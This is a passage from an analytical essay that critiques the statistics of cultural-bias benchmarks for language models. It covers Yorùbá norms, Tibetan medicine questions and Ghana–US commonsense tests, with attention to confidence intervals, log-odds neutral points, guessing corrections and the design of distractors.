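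For 6 out of 65, the formula gives an interval of 4.3% to 18.7%. Its midpoint is 11.5%, a little above the observed 9.2%, because the formula pulls results from small samples toward 50%. The table gives the intervals for all the AfriNORM scores.

| Model | Default, English | Default, Yorùbá | Invented violation, English | Invented violation, Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4–19% | 4–19% | 2–13% | 28–51% |
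| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1–11% | 1–11% | 0–8% | 3–17% |
| GPT-5 | 0–6% | 0–8% | 0–8% | 4–19% |

Even if Llama's true default rate were twice as high in one language as in the other, the test would probably not detect it. Measuring a rate of 9% to within three percentage points would take about 360 questions. But the rise in Llama's invented violations is far too large to be sampling error.

These intervals may still be too narrow, because they treat the questions as independent. AfriNORM's 65 questions cover only 11 topics, and its invented violations are based on related scenarios, so one misunderstood rule could cause several errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals which ignore clusters of related questions contain the true score less often than they should.

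Each question appears in both languages, so it is better to compare the answers question by question. GPT-5 went from 64 correct answers in English to 58 in Yorùbá. If the question it missed in English was also one of the seven it missed in Yorùbá, then six answers changed, all for the worse. Random changes would be that one-sided about 3% of the time. If it got that question right in Yorùbá, then seven answers changed for the worse and one for the better, which would happen by chance 7% of the time. The published totals are compatible with both cases. Gemini's score fell by four, which would be inconclusive even if none of its answers improved, because random changes would be that one-sided about 13% of the time.

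The same formula works for shares of errors. In Yorùbá, the interval for the default's share of Llama's errors is 9% to 36%, well below the 50% expected by chance, so these errors clearly lean away from the default. In English, the interval is 35% to 88%, which includes 50%, so Llama's nine errors don't show a lean in either direction. A 67% share would have to come from about 40 errors to make chance an unlikely explanation, which would take about 300 questions at Llama's English error rate.

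Gali and colleagues say that the steady UCBS implies a "statistically measurable bias" toward universal common sense. Their data don't support this. Even with the English errors of all three models pooled, only 8 of 13 were default choices, and a fair coin would land heads at least 8 times in 13 flips 29% of the time. In Yorùbá, 9 of 45 errors were default choices, far fewer than half.

### Is it cultural confusion?

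Llama's results support well the other part of their conclusion, that bias toward general answers does not explain the drop in Yorùbá. Llama made 22 more errors in Yorùbá than in English, and the number of invented violations also rose by 22. The other two models show the same pattern. Invented violations made up all four of Gemini's additional errors and five of GPT-5's six, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

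It is much less certain that the cause is *cultural* confusion, since Llama may just read Yorùbá badly. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trains existing models further on African languages, reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.6% in English and 30.7% in Yorùbá on Belebele, a four-option reading test where guessing would give 25%. Gali and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions, which may do somewhat better, but a model that can hardly follow a paragraph can't be expected to apply a norm to it. In English, Llama answered 86% of the AfriNORM questions correctly, so it seems to know most of these norms or can work them out from the options.

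Yet Llama wasn't just guessing in Yorùbá either. Its accuracy was 52%, and chance with three options is 33%, though Gali and colleagues describe the result as "barely above random chance". A guesser would get about 22 questions right, and would reach Llama's 34 roughly once in a thousand tests. It would also divide its errors about evenly between the two wrong options, like the models in *ADAGE* that couldn't follow Amharic, whereas Llama's 31 errors split 25 to 6.

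Llama may have recognised the default as out of place and then guessed between the other two options, which would explain both facts. It avoided the default on 59 questions and was right on 34 of them, or 58%. A coin tossed 59 times gives a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. "Barely above random chance" would then be nearly right, but with chance at 50%. BioMistral-7B did much the same with its two herbs.

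A model might need little Yorùbá to rule out the default. The English prompt template labels each question a "Yoruba cultural/social scenario". In Ade's case, the norm and the invented violation are both strict rules (he must greet, he must not greet), while the default allows him to wait. A model that associates tradition with strict rules could reject the lenient option after recognising a word or two. If many questions follow this pattern, the UCBS may be low because the default is easy to spot, and a model with a low score could still give generic advice in response to an open question. The default also reflects only one chatbot's idea of normal behaviour.

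The order of the options could also be a cause, since Gali and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled them. They put the correct answer first when writing the options, and in Ade's question the default comes second and the invented violation last. If most questions kept that order, a model that tended to pick the last option on questions it couldn't answer would produce Llama's pattern.

A second printed question suggests that the order did vary. A man comes home, finds his wife sitting and has to greet her. In English, Llama dismissed option A as a generic English greeting and chose option C, "E ku ijoko", a greeting for someone who is seated and presumably the correct answer. It mistranslated the phrase as "Welcome, I have returned", so it may have been right for the wrong reason. In Yorùbá it chose option A, which it translated as "welcome back, my love". If the options were in the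 same order in both languages, Llama chose the default in Yorùbá. The paper's one example of Llama changing its answer in Yorùbá would then show the rarer kind of error, which the paper says does not explain the drop.

A model that reads Yorùbá well may choose an invented violation because it confuses two Yorùbá norms. But since the option contains made-up details, the model may instead accept any rule that sounds strict and traditional. An unmarked control, such as a strict rule with no basis in Yorùbá culture, would help to separate these explanations.

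Three experiments could test whether poor reading of Yorùbá explains the errors. The first would pair the Yorùbá scenarios with English options, and the English scenarios with Yorùbá options, to see which half causes the errors. The second would show Llama the Yorùbá options alone. If it still avoids the default, it is rejecting that option without using the scenario. The third would run the test on AfriqueLlama-8B, which *AfriqueLLM* made by training the same base model on more African text, and which scores 41.4% on Belebele in Yorùbá. If a model that reads Yorùbá better chooses fewer invented violations, much of what the DBS counts as cultural confusion is probably difficulty with the language.

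## Which way errors lean: the Tibetan medicine test

The Yorùbá test produced too few errors in English to show a lean, and its default option doesn't represent any particular culture. *TreeProbe*, published in August 2026, has 3,289 multiple-choice questions on Tibetan medicine, about fifty times as many as the Yorùbá test. Each question has one wrong answer from Traditional Chinese Medicine and one from biomedicine, the medicine of modern hospitals. A model's errors can therefore show whether it leans away from Tibetan medicine and, if so, toward which of the other two systems.

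Tibetan medicine explains illness as an imbalance among three humours: *rlung* (wind), *tripa* (bile) and *beken* (phlegm). Its physicians examine the tongue, urine and pulse, and treat patients through diet, lifestyle, medicines and external therapies. The test questions draw on Tibetan medicine's founding text, the *Four Tantras*, and cover 467 diseases. Some ask for a single fact, either the disease's name or the humour that is out of balance, and the rest ask for one of the four kinds of treatment.

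### How the options are written

Suppose a model must identify the condition of a patient who has a poor appetite, belches often and feels cold after meals. This example is invented, but its answer options come from the same sources as those in the real test.

| Option | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A beken disorder | GPT-5.4, working from a passage of the *Four Tantras* |
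| Tibetan distractor | A tripa disorder | A Tibetan medicine expert who has seen the correct answer |
| Chinese-medicine distractor | Spleen qi deficiency | Physicians of Chinese medicine who have not seen it |
| Biomedical distractor | Chronic gastritis | Biomedical physicians who have not seen it |

The Tibetan option is a local distractor and the two outside options are culturally marked. The researchers produced the outside options in three steps:

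1. A Tibetan medicine expert rewrites the question in Chinese as a neutral case description, taking out every term that belongs to Tibetan medicine.
2. Three physicians of Chinese medicine and three biomedical physicians read the description and give the most likely answer in their own system. The two groups do not confer.
3. Annotators translate the answers into Tibetan, and the physicians check that the meaning has survived.

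The options here come from physicians who were trying to answer correctly, so they are things a real practitioner might say. This avoids the exaggerated wording of the Western option in the Igbo proverb question.

It also makes the distractors unequal. The outside options are honest attempts to solve the case, while the Tibetan one is deliberately wrong, made by swapping in a neighbouring value, such as another humour, or a value from the wrong category, such as a tongue sign when the question asks about the pulse. A model with no cultural lean could choose an honest answer over a misplaced tongue sign because it is more plausible. On other questions, the Tibetan distractor may have the advantage. If a question asks which humour is out of balance, "chronic gastritis" is the wrong kind of answer. Showing the models the options without the questions, as Nimo and colleagues did, would reveal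 which effect is stronger, but the paper reports no such run.

The neutral descriptions must also have worked better for some questions than for others. Questions asking for a single fact average under 17 tokens, little more than the name of a disease and the fact wanted. Without the Tibetan terms, an outside physician would have had almost no case details to work from.

Before accepting a question, the researchers checked that no distractor was also right in Tibetan medicine, that neither outside option fitted both outside systems, and that length or wording did not give the answer away. Five experts (three Tibetan physicians, one of Chinese medicine and one biomedical) then saw the options without labels, picked the correct answer and sorted the other three by type. The researchers kept a question only if at least four experts agreed, so at least one of the two outside physicians must have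 recognised the Tibetan answer to each question kept. The check is demanding, but it favours questions whose options are easy to sort by type, and a model may be able to sort them too.

For medicines, the boundary between the Tibetan and Chinese systems is hard to draw. *A comparative study on shared-use medicines in Tibetan and Chinese medicine* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists 136 medicines used in both. The two traditions use 14% of these for similar purposes and 49% for different ones, and the uses of the rest partly overlap. Both give honey for a dry cough and rhubarb for constipation, so neither substance could serve as a Chinese-medicine distractor in questions about those conditions. A shared medicine with different uses makes an excellent distractor, but the resulting error is ambiguous. The model may be following Chinese medicine, or it may associate the medicine with Tibetan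 practice but not with its correct Tibetan use.

The options don't include India, so TreeProbe cannot record a lean toward it. *A quantitative comparative analysis of the Four Medical Tantras of Tibetan medicine* reports that a classic of Ayurveda, the Indian medical tradition, reached Tibet in translation in the 10th century.

### Two log-odds scores

TreeProbe turns the errors into two scores. The Ontology Drift Log-Odds (ODLO) compares outside errors with Tibetan ones, and the Biomedical–TCM Drift Log-Odds (BTD-LO) compares the two kinds of outside error:

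$$\text{ODLO} = \log \frac{N_{\text{Chinese}} + N_{\text{biomedical}} + 0.5}{N_{\text{Tibetan}} + 0.5}$$

$$\text{BTD-LO} = \log \frac{N_{\text{biomedical}} + 0.5}{N_{\text{Chinese}} + 0.5}$$

Each $N$ is the number of times the model chose that distractor. Like the marked share of errors, both scores leave out correct answers. The ratio inside the logarithm is the odds, and taking the logarithm puts opposite leans at equal distances from zero. With natural logarithms, odds of 2 to 1 give 0.69 and odds of 1 to 2 give −0.69.

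The table applies both scores, in natural logarithms, to three invented models that each made 300 errors.

| | Chinese medicine | Biomedicine | Tibetan | Outside share of errors | ODLO | BTD-LO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67% | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Lean toward Chinese medicine | 150 | 90 | 60 | 80% | 1.38 | −0.51 |
| Lean toward Tibetan confusion | 80 | 80 | 140 | 53% | 0.13 | 0.00 |

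For the second model, the ODLO is the logarithm of 240.5/60.5 and the BTD-LO is the logarithm of 90.5/150.5.

Adding 0.5 keeps the scores finite when a model never chooses one of the options. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* calls this common practice for tables with an empty cell. Adding 0.5 also helps correct log-odds from small samples, which tend to be too extreme. Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler (2016), in *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables*, describe adding 0.5 to both counts as the standard correction.

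In the ODLO, though, the correction pulls scores toward 0 instead of 0.69, the value for random choice. A model with four outside errors and two Tibetan ones has the 2-to-1 odds of random choice, yet it scores 0.59. Adding 0.5 for each option, and so 1 for the two outside options together, would give 0.69. The difference is negligible with more than a thousand errors per model, but it would matter for anyone applying the score to a test as small as AfriNORM.

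### Where zero is not neutral

Random errors give an ODLO of 0.69, because two of the three distractors come from outside systems. TreeProbe is therefore mistaken to treat any score above 0 as drift toward those systems. The third invented model, for example, scores above 0 even though it chose the Tibetan distractor far more often than chance.

In general, if $m$ of the $d$ distractors are marked, random errors give

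$$\text{neutral point} = \log \frac{m}{d-m}$$

This is the previous section's chance share, written as log-odds. It is 0 only when half the distractors are marked, as in AfriNORM. With one marked distractor in three, it would be −0.69, so a score of 0 would indicate a clear lean toward the marked option.

The researchers tested six models available in the spring of 2026. They gave the instructions in English, left the questions and options in Tibetan, and shuffled the options. The accuracies below are averages over the seven tasks, and guessing would give 25%.

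| Model | Accuracy without an example | Accuracy with one example | Lean among outside errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.6% | 64.3% | Close to even |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.9% | 65.9% | Chinese medicine |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 65.5% | Biomedicine |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.1% | 57.5% | Chinese medicine |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 44.0% | Chinese medicine |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 45.2% | Biomedicine |

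All six models had an ODLO above 0.48, and Claude had the highest, 0.91. TreeProbe concludes that errors consistently drift toward an outside medical system and points out that no model falls in the "Tibetan confusion" half of its chart. But to fall in that half, a model would have to choose the single Tibetan distractor more often than the two outside ones combined.

The paper doesn't specify which logarithm the researchers used, and that choice determines whether the results show any drift in the models. The table converts both ends of the reported range back into outside shares of errors, for comparison with the 67% expected by chance.

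| Logarithm | Score for random errors | Outside share at 0.48 | Outside share at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.69 | 62% | 71% |
| Base 10 | 0.30 | 75% | 89% |
| Base 2 | 1.00 | 58% | 65% |

With base 10, every model chose outside options more often than chance, and TreeProbe's conclusion holds. With natural logarithms, the range includes values above and below 67%, so some models may have leaned slightly toward Tibetan confusion. With base 2, every model leaned that way. Natural logarithms are the most likely, since they are the usual choice for log-odds and the default "log" function in most programming languages. The raw counts would show which way the models leaned.

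If the logarithms are natural, even the largest drift is modest. Claude's accuracies imply that it made about 1,930 errors when it had no example to follow. About 1,380 of them (71%) went to outside options, some 90 more than random choice would produce. This excess is probably too large to be sampling error, but it can't explain an accuracy of 41%. TreeProbe attributes Claude's low score to "systematic biomedical reframing", but on this reading more than nine in ten of its errors would remain without the excess.

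Giving the models one worked example moved both scores toward 0, which the researchers describe as weakening the cultural part of the error. That is right for the BTD-LO. On the ODLO, however, a move from 0.7 to 0.5 in natural logarithms means that a model's errors have gone from looking random to leaning toward the Tibetan distractor. This could still be progress if the example taught the model to recognise options in Tibetan terms, but the model would be replacing one kind of mistake with another.

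A test with two outside distractors can produce a negative score. The African herbal test by Nimo and colleagues has the same layout, and its Western shares of 4% to 27% with the full case correspond to log-odds of about −3.2 to −1.0. Those questions asked for a herb, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but TreeProbe's models were clearly not just picking whatever sounded traditional.

Even 0.69 is only a reference point, because some distractors attract more models than others. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted the choices of 189 models on 31,554 questions, giving each option $k$ of question $i$ its own pull. In the basic version of their method, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ chooses the option is

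$$p_{ik} = \frac{\exp(a_{ik}\theta + c_{ik})}{\sum_{k'} \exp(a_{ik'}\theta + c_{ik'})}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is how attractive the option is to an average model, and $a_{ik}$ is how that attractiveness changes with ability. The wrong answers were so systematic that Fei and colleagues could rank the models using only those answers and get nearly the same order as with all the answers (rank correlation 0.94).

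A statistical model like this could give TreeProbe a better baseline. One could estimate the pull of each option from many language models' answers, then check whether a particular language model chooses the biomedical options more often than its ability predicts. This comparison can't detect a lean toward biomedicine that all the language models share, because the lean would show up as high values of $c_{ik}$ for the biomedical options and no single model would stand out.

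The models' difficulty with Tibetan makes their errors harder to interpret, as it did with Yorùbá. *Towards the Roof of the World* (2026), a survey of language technology for Tibetan, reports that most models scored below a random baseline on a general Tibetan benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B, an older relative of the Qwen model above, scored 84.7% on a Chinese knowledge test and 16.5% on its Tibetan counterpart. The newer models can clearly read some Tibetan, since GPT-5.4 answered 91% of TreeProbe's lifestyle questions correctly. It scored only 31% on naming the disease, where common sense about rest and cold weather helps less. The TreeProbe researchers suggest asking the same questions in Tibetan, Chinese and English to show how much of the lean comes from the language.

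### Biomedicine or Chinese medicine

The second score, BTD-LO, avoids the problem with zero. Each question has one option from each outside system, so random errors give a score of 0 whatever the logarithm's base. GLM-4.7 scored −0.52, more than twice as far from zero as any other model, and Claude scored +0.17. If the scores use natural logarithms, about 63% of GLM's outside errors were Chinese and 54% of Claude's were biomedical. If they use base 10, the figures are 77% and 60%.

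Comparing the two models is more informative than comparing either with zero, because if the Chinese options were simply better written, both models should have favoured them. The odds that an outside error was Chinese rather than biomedical were about twice as high for GLM as for Claude, again in natural logarithms. Some of the gap could arise because the models did not err on exactly the same questions, but a difference this large probably reflects the models themselves.

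The cause of the difference is less clear. TreeProbe offers two explanations. The first is that the models were trained on different mixtures of text, so GLM, from a Chinese company, was trained on more text about Chinese medicine. The second is that Tibetan and Chinese medical terms resemble each other, which makes a Chinese answer look plausible even to a model without unusual exposure to Chinese medicine. The researchers need the second explanation for Gemini, an American model that leans toward Chinese medicine. But Claude and GPT-5.4 lean the other way despite the same resemblance, and Qwen, from another Chinese company, is nearly balanced. The paper doesn't measure any model's training data, so both explanations remain guesses.

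Errors about treatment tended toward Chinese medicine, while errors about diagnosis and the causes of disease were more often biomedical or mixed. This fits the idea of resemblance, since Tibetan and Chinese medicine share many remedies. A model's overall BTD-LO therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a test with more diagnosis questions could make the same model look more Western.

### Two follow-up tests

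To test whether ignorance alone explained the lean, the researchers returned to questions that each model had answered correctly. They used only the four treatment tasks and kept only cases where experts from all three systems agreed that their treatments were comparable.

In the first test, six models answered questions with clear Tibetan cues by choosing among three answers, one correct in Tibetan medicine, one in Chinese medicine and one in biomedicine. The researchers reasoned that a model that had learned the Tibetan answer should therefore choose it almost every time. Four of the models chose it in 72–85% of cases. Claude chose it in about 58% and DeepSeek in only 50%, with 26.7% of DeepSeek's choices going to Chinese medicine and 23.0% to biomedicine.

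In the second test, the researchers replaced the answer from each model's favoured outside system with one that was wrong even within that system. DeepSeek chose the wrong Chinese answer in 40.5% of cases and the correct Tibetan one in 24.0%. The other models mostly avoided the wrong answer. Claude chose the wrong biomedical answer in 10.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 5.8%, while Gemini, GLM and Qwen each chose the wrong Chinese answer in fewer than 12%.

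TreeProbe takes DeepSeek's result as a sign that some models follow a preferred outside system whether or not the answer is right. Comparing the two tests makes this hard to accept. The last figure in the right-hand column is based on the assumption that all the remaining choices were biomedical.

| DeepSeek's choice | Chinese answer right | Chinese answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 50% | 24% |
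| Chinese medicine | 27% | 40.5% |
| Biomedicine | 23% | 35.5% |

DeepSeek chose the Chinese answer more often after a wrong one replaced the original. A strong preference for Chinese medicine could explain why the figure didn't fall, but not why it rose, or why the biomedical answer gained on the Tibetan one when neither had changed. The two tests may have used different questions, or the replacement answers may have been more attractive for some unrelated reason, such as their wording. The paper doesn't report how many questions either test contained, so the changes could also be due to chance.

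Claude's figures are easier to interpret. It chose the biomedical answer in 20.9% of cases when that answer was right and about half as often when it was wrong, so its choices depended partly on whether the treatment fitted the disease.

### Whether one correct answer proves knowledge

Both tests rely on the assumption that a model knew the answer if it answered correctly once. DeepSeek's results on the diet questions show how weak that assumption can be. It answered 77 of 490 correctly (15.7%), when guessing would have produced about 122. Those 77 questions still counted as ones it knew, and they were candidates for the follow-up tests.

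A rough correction estimates how many correct answers could be luck. If a model guesses evenly among four options on questions it can't answer, it will get about one right for every three it gets wrong. The counts below come from DeepSeek's published accuracies on prompts without an example.

| Task | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers that luck could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 77 | 413 | All 77 |
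| Lifestyle | 384 | 113 | 38 |
| Medication | 128 | 131 | 44 |
| External therapy | 121 | 234 | 78 |

Up to 237 of the 710 correct answers, a third, could have been lucky guesses. With that many lucky guesses, if DeepSeek had kept the Tibetan answer on every question it knew and chosen at random on the others, it would have chosen the Tibetan answer about 78% of the time in the first test. It did so 50% of the time, so luck explains less than half of the shortfall, unless the final selection contained many questions on diet and external therapy.

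DeepSeek's wrong answers were split evenly between the two outside systems, which also suggests guessing. Claude's split was even closer, at 21.0% and 20.9%. These are the two least accurate models, so their candidates should include the most lucky answers. GLM, Gemini and Qwen were more accurate and kept the Tibetan answer more often. When they didn't, they mainly chose the answer from Chinese medicine, which looks more like a preference.

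But blind guessing can't fully explain DeepSeek's score on diet, because 77 is far below the 122 expected from guessing. Something was drawing it to the wrong options. If most of its 413 errors were Chinese, they would be some of the best evidence of a lean in the test. The paper breaks errors down only by branch of medicine and includes diet under treatment, so we can't tell how many of the diet errors were Chinese.

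The first test has a further problem. The original questions already had a Chinese and a biomedical option, which physicians had written as the right answers in their own systems, and DeepSeek had chosen neither. The new version was therefore much like the old one with the Tibetan distractor removed, and a model that knew the material well should find that easier. If DeepSeek changed its answer half the time, the simplest explanation is that its first answer was unstable.

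*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual knowledge, also treats a single response as a noisy estimate. It samples eight responses to separate facts that a model gets right at least once from those it gets right every time. *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge in many languages, took up to 32 responses per question and found a wide gap between a model's best and worst responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better when its best answer counted than when it had only one try, so it sometimes gave the correct answer without reliably knowing it.

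*KScope* (2025) calls the middle case "conflicting correct" knowledge, meaning that the right answer is one of several the model tends to give. DeepSeek may be in this position on many Tibetan questions, able to give either a Tibetan or a Chinese answer without consistently favoring one. This is different from ignorance, and it is where a cultural preference could most affect the answer. Detecting such a preference would mean asking the same question repeatedly and seeing which answer the model gives most often.

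Repeating each question would also make the selection stricter. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a guesser facing five options would get ten out of ten right about once in ten million attempts. With TreeProbe's four options, reshuffled each time, a guesser would get even three in a row right only once in 64 attempts.

The follow-up tests also need a control that repeats the original question with only the order of the options changed. If DeepSeek chose the Tibetan answer again only 55% of the time in this control, its 50% rate in the first test would be almost entirely due to inconsistency. If it chose the Tibetan answer again 90% of the time, the drop to 50% would be strong evidence that removing the Tibetan distractor, or substituting new outside answers, had changed its choice.

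## How replacing the wrong answers changes the result

TreeProbe's follow-up tests changed several options at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected DeepSeek's answers. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (Acquaye, An and Rudinger, 2024) reports a cleaner experiment that keeps the question and correct answer fixed and varies only the wrong answers. It uses AMAMMERE, a test of everyday knowledge in Ghana and the United States. The models tested are now more than two years old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but the design is still useful. Ghana also remains hard for some newer models. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), which asks open questions about pictures, the best of seven models scored about 35% on Ghana.

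### Four answers from three surveys

Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, picked 200 questions from three existing commonsense benchmarks, looking for ones whose official answers Ghanaians would probably reject. The test therefore focuses on differences between the two countries, and its scores don't show how often a model is wrong about Ghana in general.

Each question has three versions. One about saving coins mentions pesewas in the Ghanaian version, pennies in the American version and only "coins" in the unspecified version. The researchers then ran three surveys with 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers:

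1. People from each country wrote a correct answer for their own culture and a wrong answer that would take some thought to rule out.
2. People rated the answers from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The researchers kept the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answer from each country. If the two countries' best answers were too similar, they moved down the list until they found a contrast.
3. Between four and seven people from each country saw all four answers and chose the best one for their culture. A question stayed in the test only if at least three quarters of them agreed and their choice matched the highest-rated answer.

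Feedback from the volunteers led to 25 extra questions, and 175 of the 225 survived the last survey. With three versions of each, the test has 525 questions. These are the four answers about coins:

| | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | Susu box (a savings box) | Piggy bank |
| Worst answer | Asanka (a grinding bowl) | Wishing well |

In the Ghanaian version, the piggy bank is a culturally marked distractor and the asanka, a grinding bowl, is a local distractor. Hardly anyone would save coins in an asanka. The first survey asked for wrong answers that were not too obvious, but the second kept the ones people found least likely.

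The researchers had a reason to use very implausible distractors. In a related paper, *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 plausibility ratings for the options of 250 questions. On more than a fifth of the questions, the option that people rated most plausible was not the official answer. Very implausible distractors avoid such disputes, but they also make the questions easier.

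### One question, three sets of options

Acquaye and colleagues tested eight models on the Ghanaian and American versions with all four answers, with only the two best answers, and with only the best and worst answers from that version's country. Meta's Llama3-70B did best. Its accuracy on the Ghanaian questions rose from 60% with all four options to 67% with the two best answers and 87.7% with only the Ghanaian options.

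Part of the difference may come from guessing, since a guesser gets 25% with four options and 50% with two. The standard correction assumes that a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. If $c$ is the accuracy of pure guessing, its total accuracy is $p = k + (1-k)c$, which gives

$$k = \frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

A model that only guesses scores 0 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. Teachers often use an equivalent form that subtracts a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones (Frary, 2025, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*). *MuseBench* (2026), a test on the audiovisual arts, uses the correction because its questions have different numbers of options. The table shows the correction applied to Llama3-70B.

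| Options shown | Chance | Ghana | Ghana, corrected | US | US, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 25% | 60% | 47% | 77% | 69% |
| Both countries' best answers | 50% | 67% | 34% | 82% | 64% |
| Best and worst answers from the country in question | 50% | 87.7% | 75% | 95.6% | 91% |

The model did better on the United States with every set of wrong answers, before and after the correction. Taking away the two worst answers raised accuracy on Ghana from 60% to 67% but lowered the corrected score from 47% to 34%, even though the model's knowledge had not changed.

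On the Ghanaian questions with all four options, Llama3-70B chose the best Ghanaian answer 60% of the time, the best American answer 33%, the worst Ghanaian answer 4.1% and the worst American answer 2.9%. Because it almost never chose the two worst answers, its odds of guessing correctly were closer to one in two than one in four. Removing those two answers didn't change how often it gave the other country's answer, which stayed at 33% on the Ghanaian questions and 18% on the American ones. The corrected score fell only because the correction assumed a 25% baseline that didn't apply.

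Psychometricians have long known about this weakness. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists partial knowledge and the ability to rule out options among the problems with this assumption. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) raises a similar doubt about language models, because their choices may depend on how common the options are in text.

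The correction depends only on the number of wrong options, but their quality can matter far more. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took groups of questions about the same passage and pooled all their options into one list. On a reading test with five questions and 20 pooled options, accuracy fell from 70% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest models, and from 96% to 92% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest. When they kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages, every text model did at least as well as on the original multiple-choice test, so the longer list lowered accuracy only when its options were plausible.

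The marked-choice rate is more useful than the corrected score for comparing AMAMMERE's option sets. The best American answer received 33% of responses on Ghana with or without the two worst answers. Removing those two answers raised its share of errors from 82.5% to 100%, but only because no other wrong option remained.

The wording of the questions may explain some of those American answers. One question asks how Kojo can make Bronya, the Ghanaian Christmas, "feel more magical for his family". The correct answer is plenty of food, drinks and games, but five of the seven models in the published example, including Llama3-70B, chose a decorated tree with presents and lights. "Magical" is a very American way to talk about Christmas, so it may have led the models to choose the tree even though the names pointed to Ghana. With the plainest of the three prompts, where the question was the only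 clue to the setting, Llama3-70B's accuracy on Ghana was 55%.

### Culture or plausibility

The two versions with two options have the same chance level, so we can compare them directly. Llama3-70B chose the best Ghanaian answer 67% of the time when the alternative was the best American answer and 87.7% when it was the worst Ghanaian one. This gap of almost 21 points doesn't necessarily measure the pull of American culture.

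With four options, the model chose one of the two American answers on about 36% of the Ghanaian questions. If its other answers stayed the same when the American options were absent, it must have answered about 77% of these questions correctly (27.7 points out of 35.9), well above the 50% expected from guessing. So on many questions where it had chosen an American answer, such as the piggy bank, it could still pick the correct Ghanaian answer (the susu box) over the wrong one (the asanka). This looks like the evidence of knowledge needed before calling such errors a preference for American answers.

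But a model could reject the asanka without knowing anything about susu boxes, as long as it knew that an asanka is a bowl. The researchers chose the Ghanaian wrong answer for being unlikely and the American one for being a good answer in America. Culture and plausibility therefore change together, and either could explain the gap. To separate them, one would set the best Ghanaian answer against four kinds of rival:

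| | Ghanaian rival | American rival |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible in Ghana | Asanka: 87.7% correct | Wishing well: not tested |
| Plausible in Ghana, but wrong | Empty milk tin (invented example): not tested | Piggy bank: 67% correct |

The two figures in each row should be about equal if only plausibility matters, and the two in each column should be about equal if only culture matters. A third possibility is that the model favors American answers only when they are plausible, in which case the figures would differ in the bottom row but not in the top row.

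The results with four options give a hint about the top row. Llama3-70B chose the worst American answer less often than the worst Ghanaian one (2.9% against 4.1%), so being American did not make a bad answer attractive. The important missing case is the milk tin, a wrong Ghanaian answer that is as believable as the piggy bank. If the model also scored only 67% against the milk tin, this comparison would no longer show an American lean.

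Researchers could build much of this design from ratings they already have. For a question about serving chicken at Christmas, the Ghanaian survey rated eight answers, and the test needed only two from each country. The ratings would have to come from Ghanaians, because a high American rating for piggy banks doesn't show how likely that answer seems to Ghanaians. Both wrong answers would also need to score clearly below the correct one, say 3 against 5, to avoid the disputes that Palta and colleagues found.

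It is easier to ask for plausible distractors than to measure how plausible they are. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) uses a prompt to rewrite the answer options for its questions about different countries. One distractor must describe the opposite of the correct behaviour, the other two should reflect real norms from another country, and all three must sound plausible. If a model chose the foreign norms more often than the opposite behaviour, this might still be because real customs are more believable than an inverted one.

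Culturally neutral controls would help here too. *World in a Frame* (2025) tested models that interpret images, using objects added to pictures as distractors instead of wrong answer options. It compared cultural objects with neutral ones, which were an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear. The cultural objects generally reduced accuracy at least as much as the neutral ones, which suggests that clutter alone did not cause the errors.

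### Options without the question

Acquaye and colleagues also showed the models the four answers without a question. If Llama3-70B avoided the Ghanaian answers because of their wording or unfamiliar terms, it should have avoided them here too. The table compares its choices with and without an unspecified question.

| Answer chosen | Options only | With an unspecified question |
|---|---|---|
| Best Ghanaian | 41.8% | 23.4% |
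| Best American | 41.6% | 68.6% |
| Worst Ghanaian | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Worst American | 6.7% | 2.7% |

The model chose the best American and Ghanaian answers equally often when it wasn't shown the question, but chose the American one almost three times as often when it was. This is good evidence that the preference doesn't come from a fixed bias against the Ghanaian wording. The American answers aren't errors, because the question doesn't specify a country. Similarly, every option in *DiSCo* (2026), a later test, is right in some culture.

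Not every model split evenly without the question. RoBERTa-base, an older and smaller model, favoured the best American answers by 35% to 25%, while Llama2-7B favoured the Ghanaian ones by 30% to 25%. But all eight models chose the American answer more often with the question than without it, by 13 to 27 percentage points. Counting only the choices made with the question would have overstated its effect on RoBERTa-base and understated its effect on Llama2-7B.

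However, this control doesn't show what a model does with no information, because the options can hint at the question. When Llama3-70B saw only the options, it chose one of the two best answers 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from blind guessing. A reader who sees "susu box", "piggy bank", "asanka" and "wishing well" together can guess that the question is about keeping coins, and the model may have done the same.

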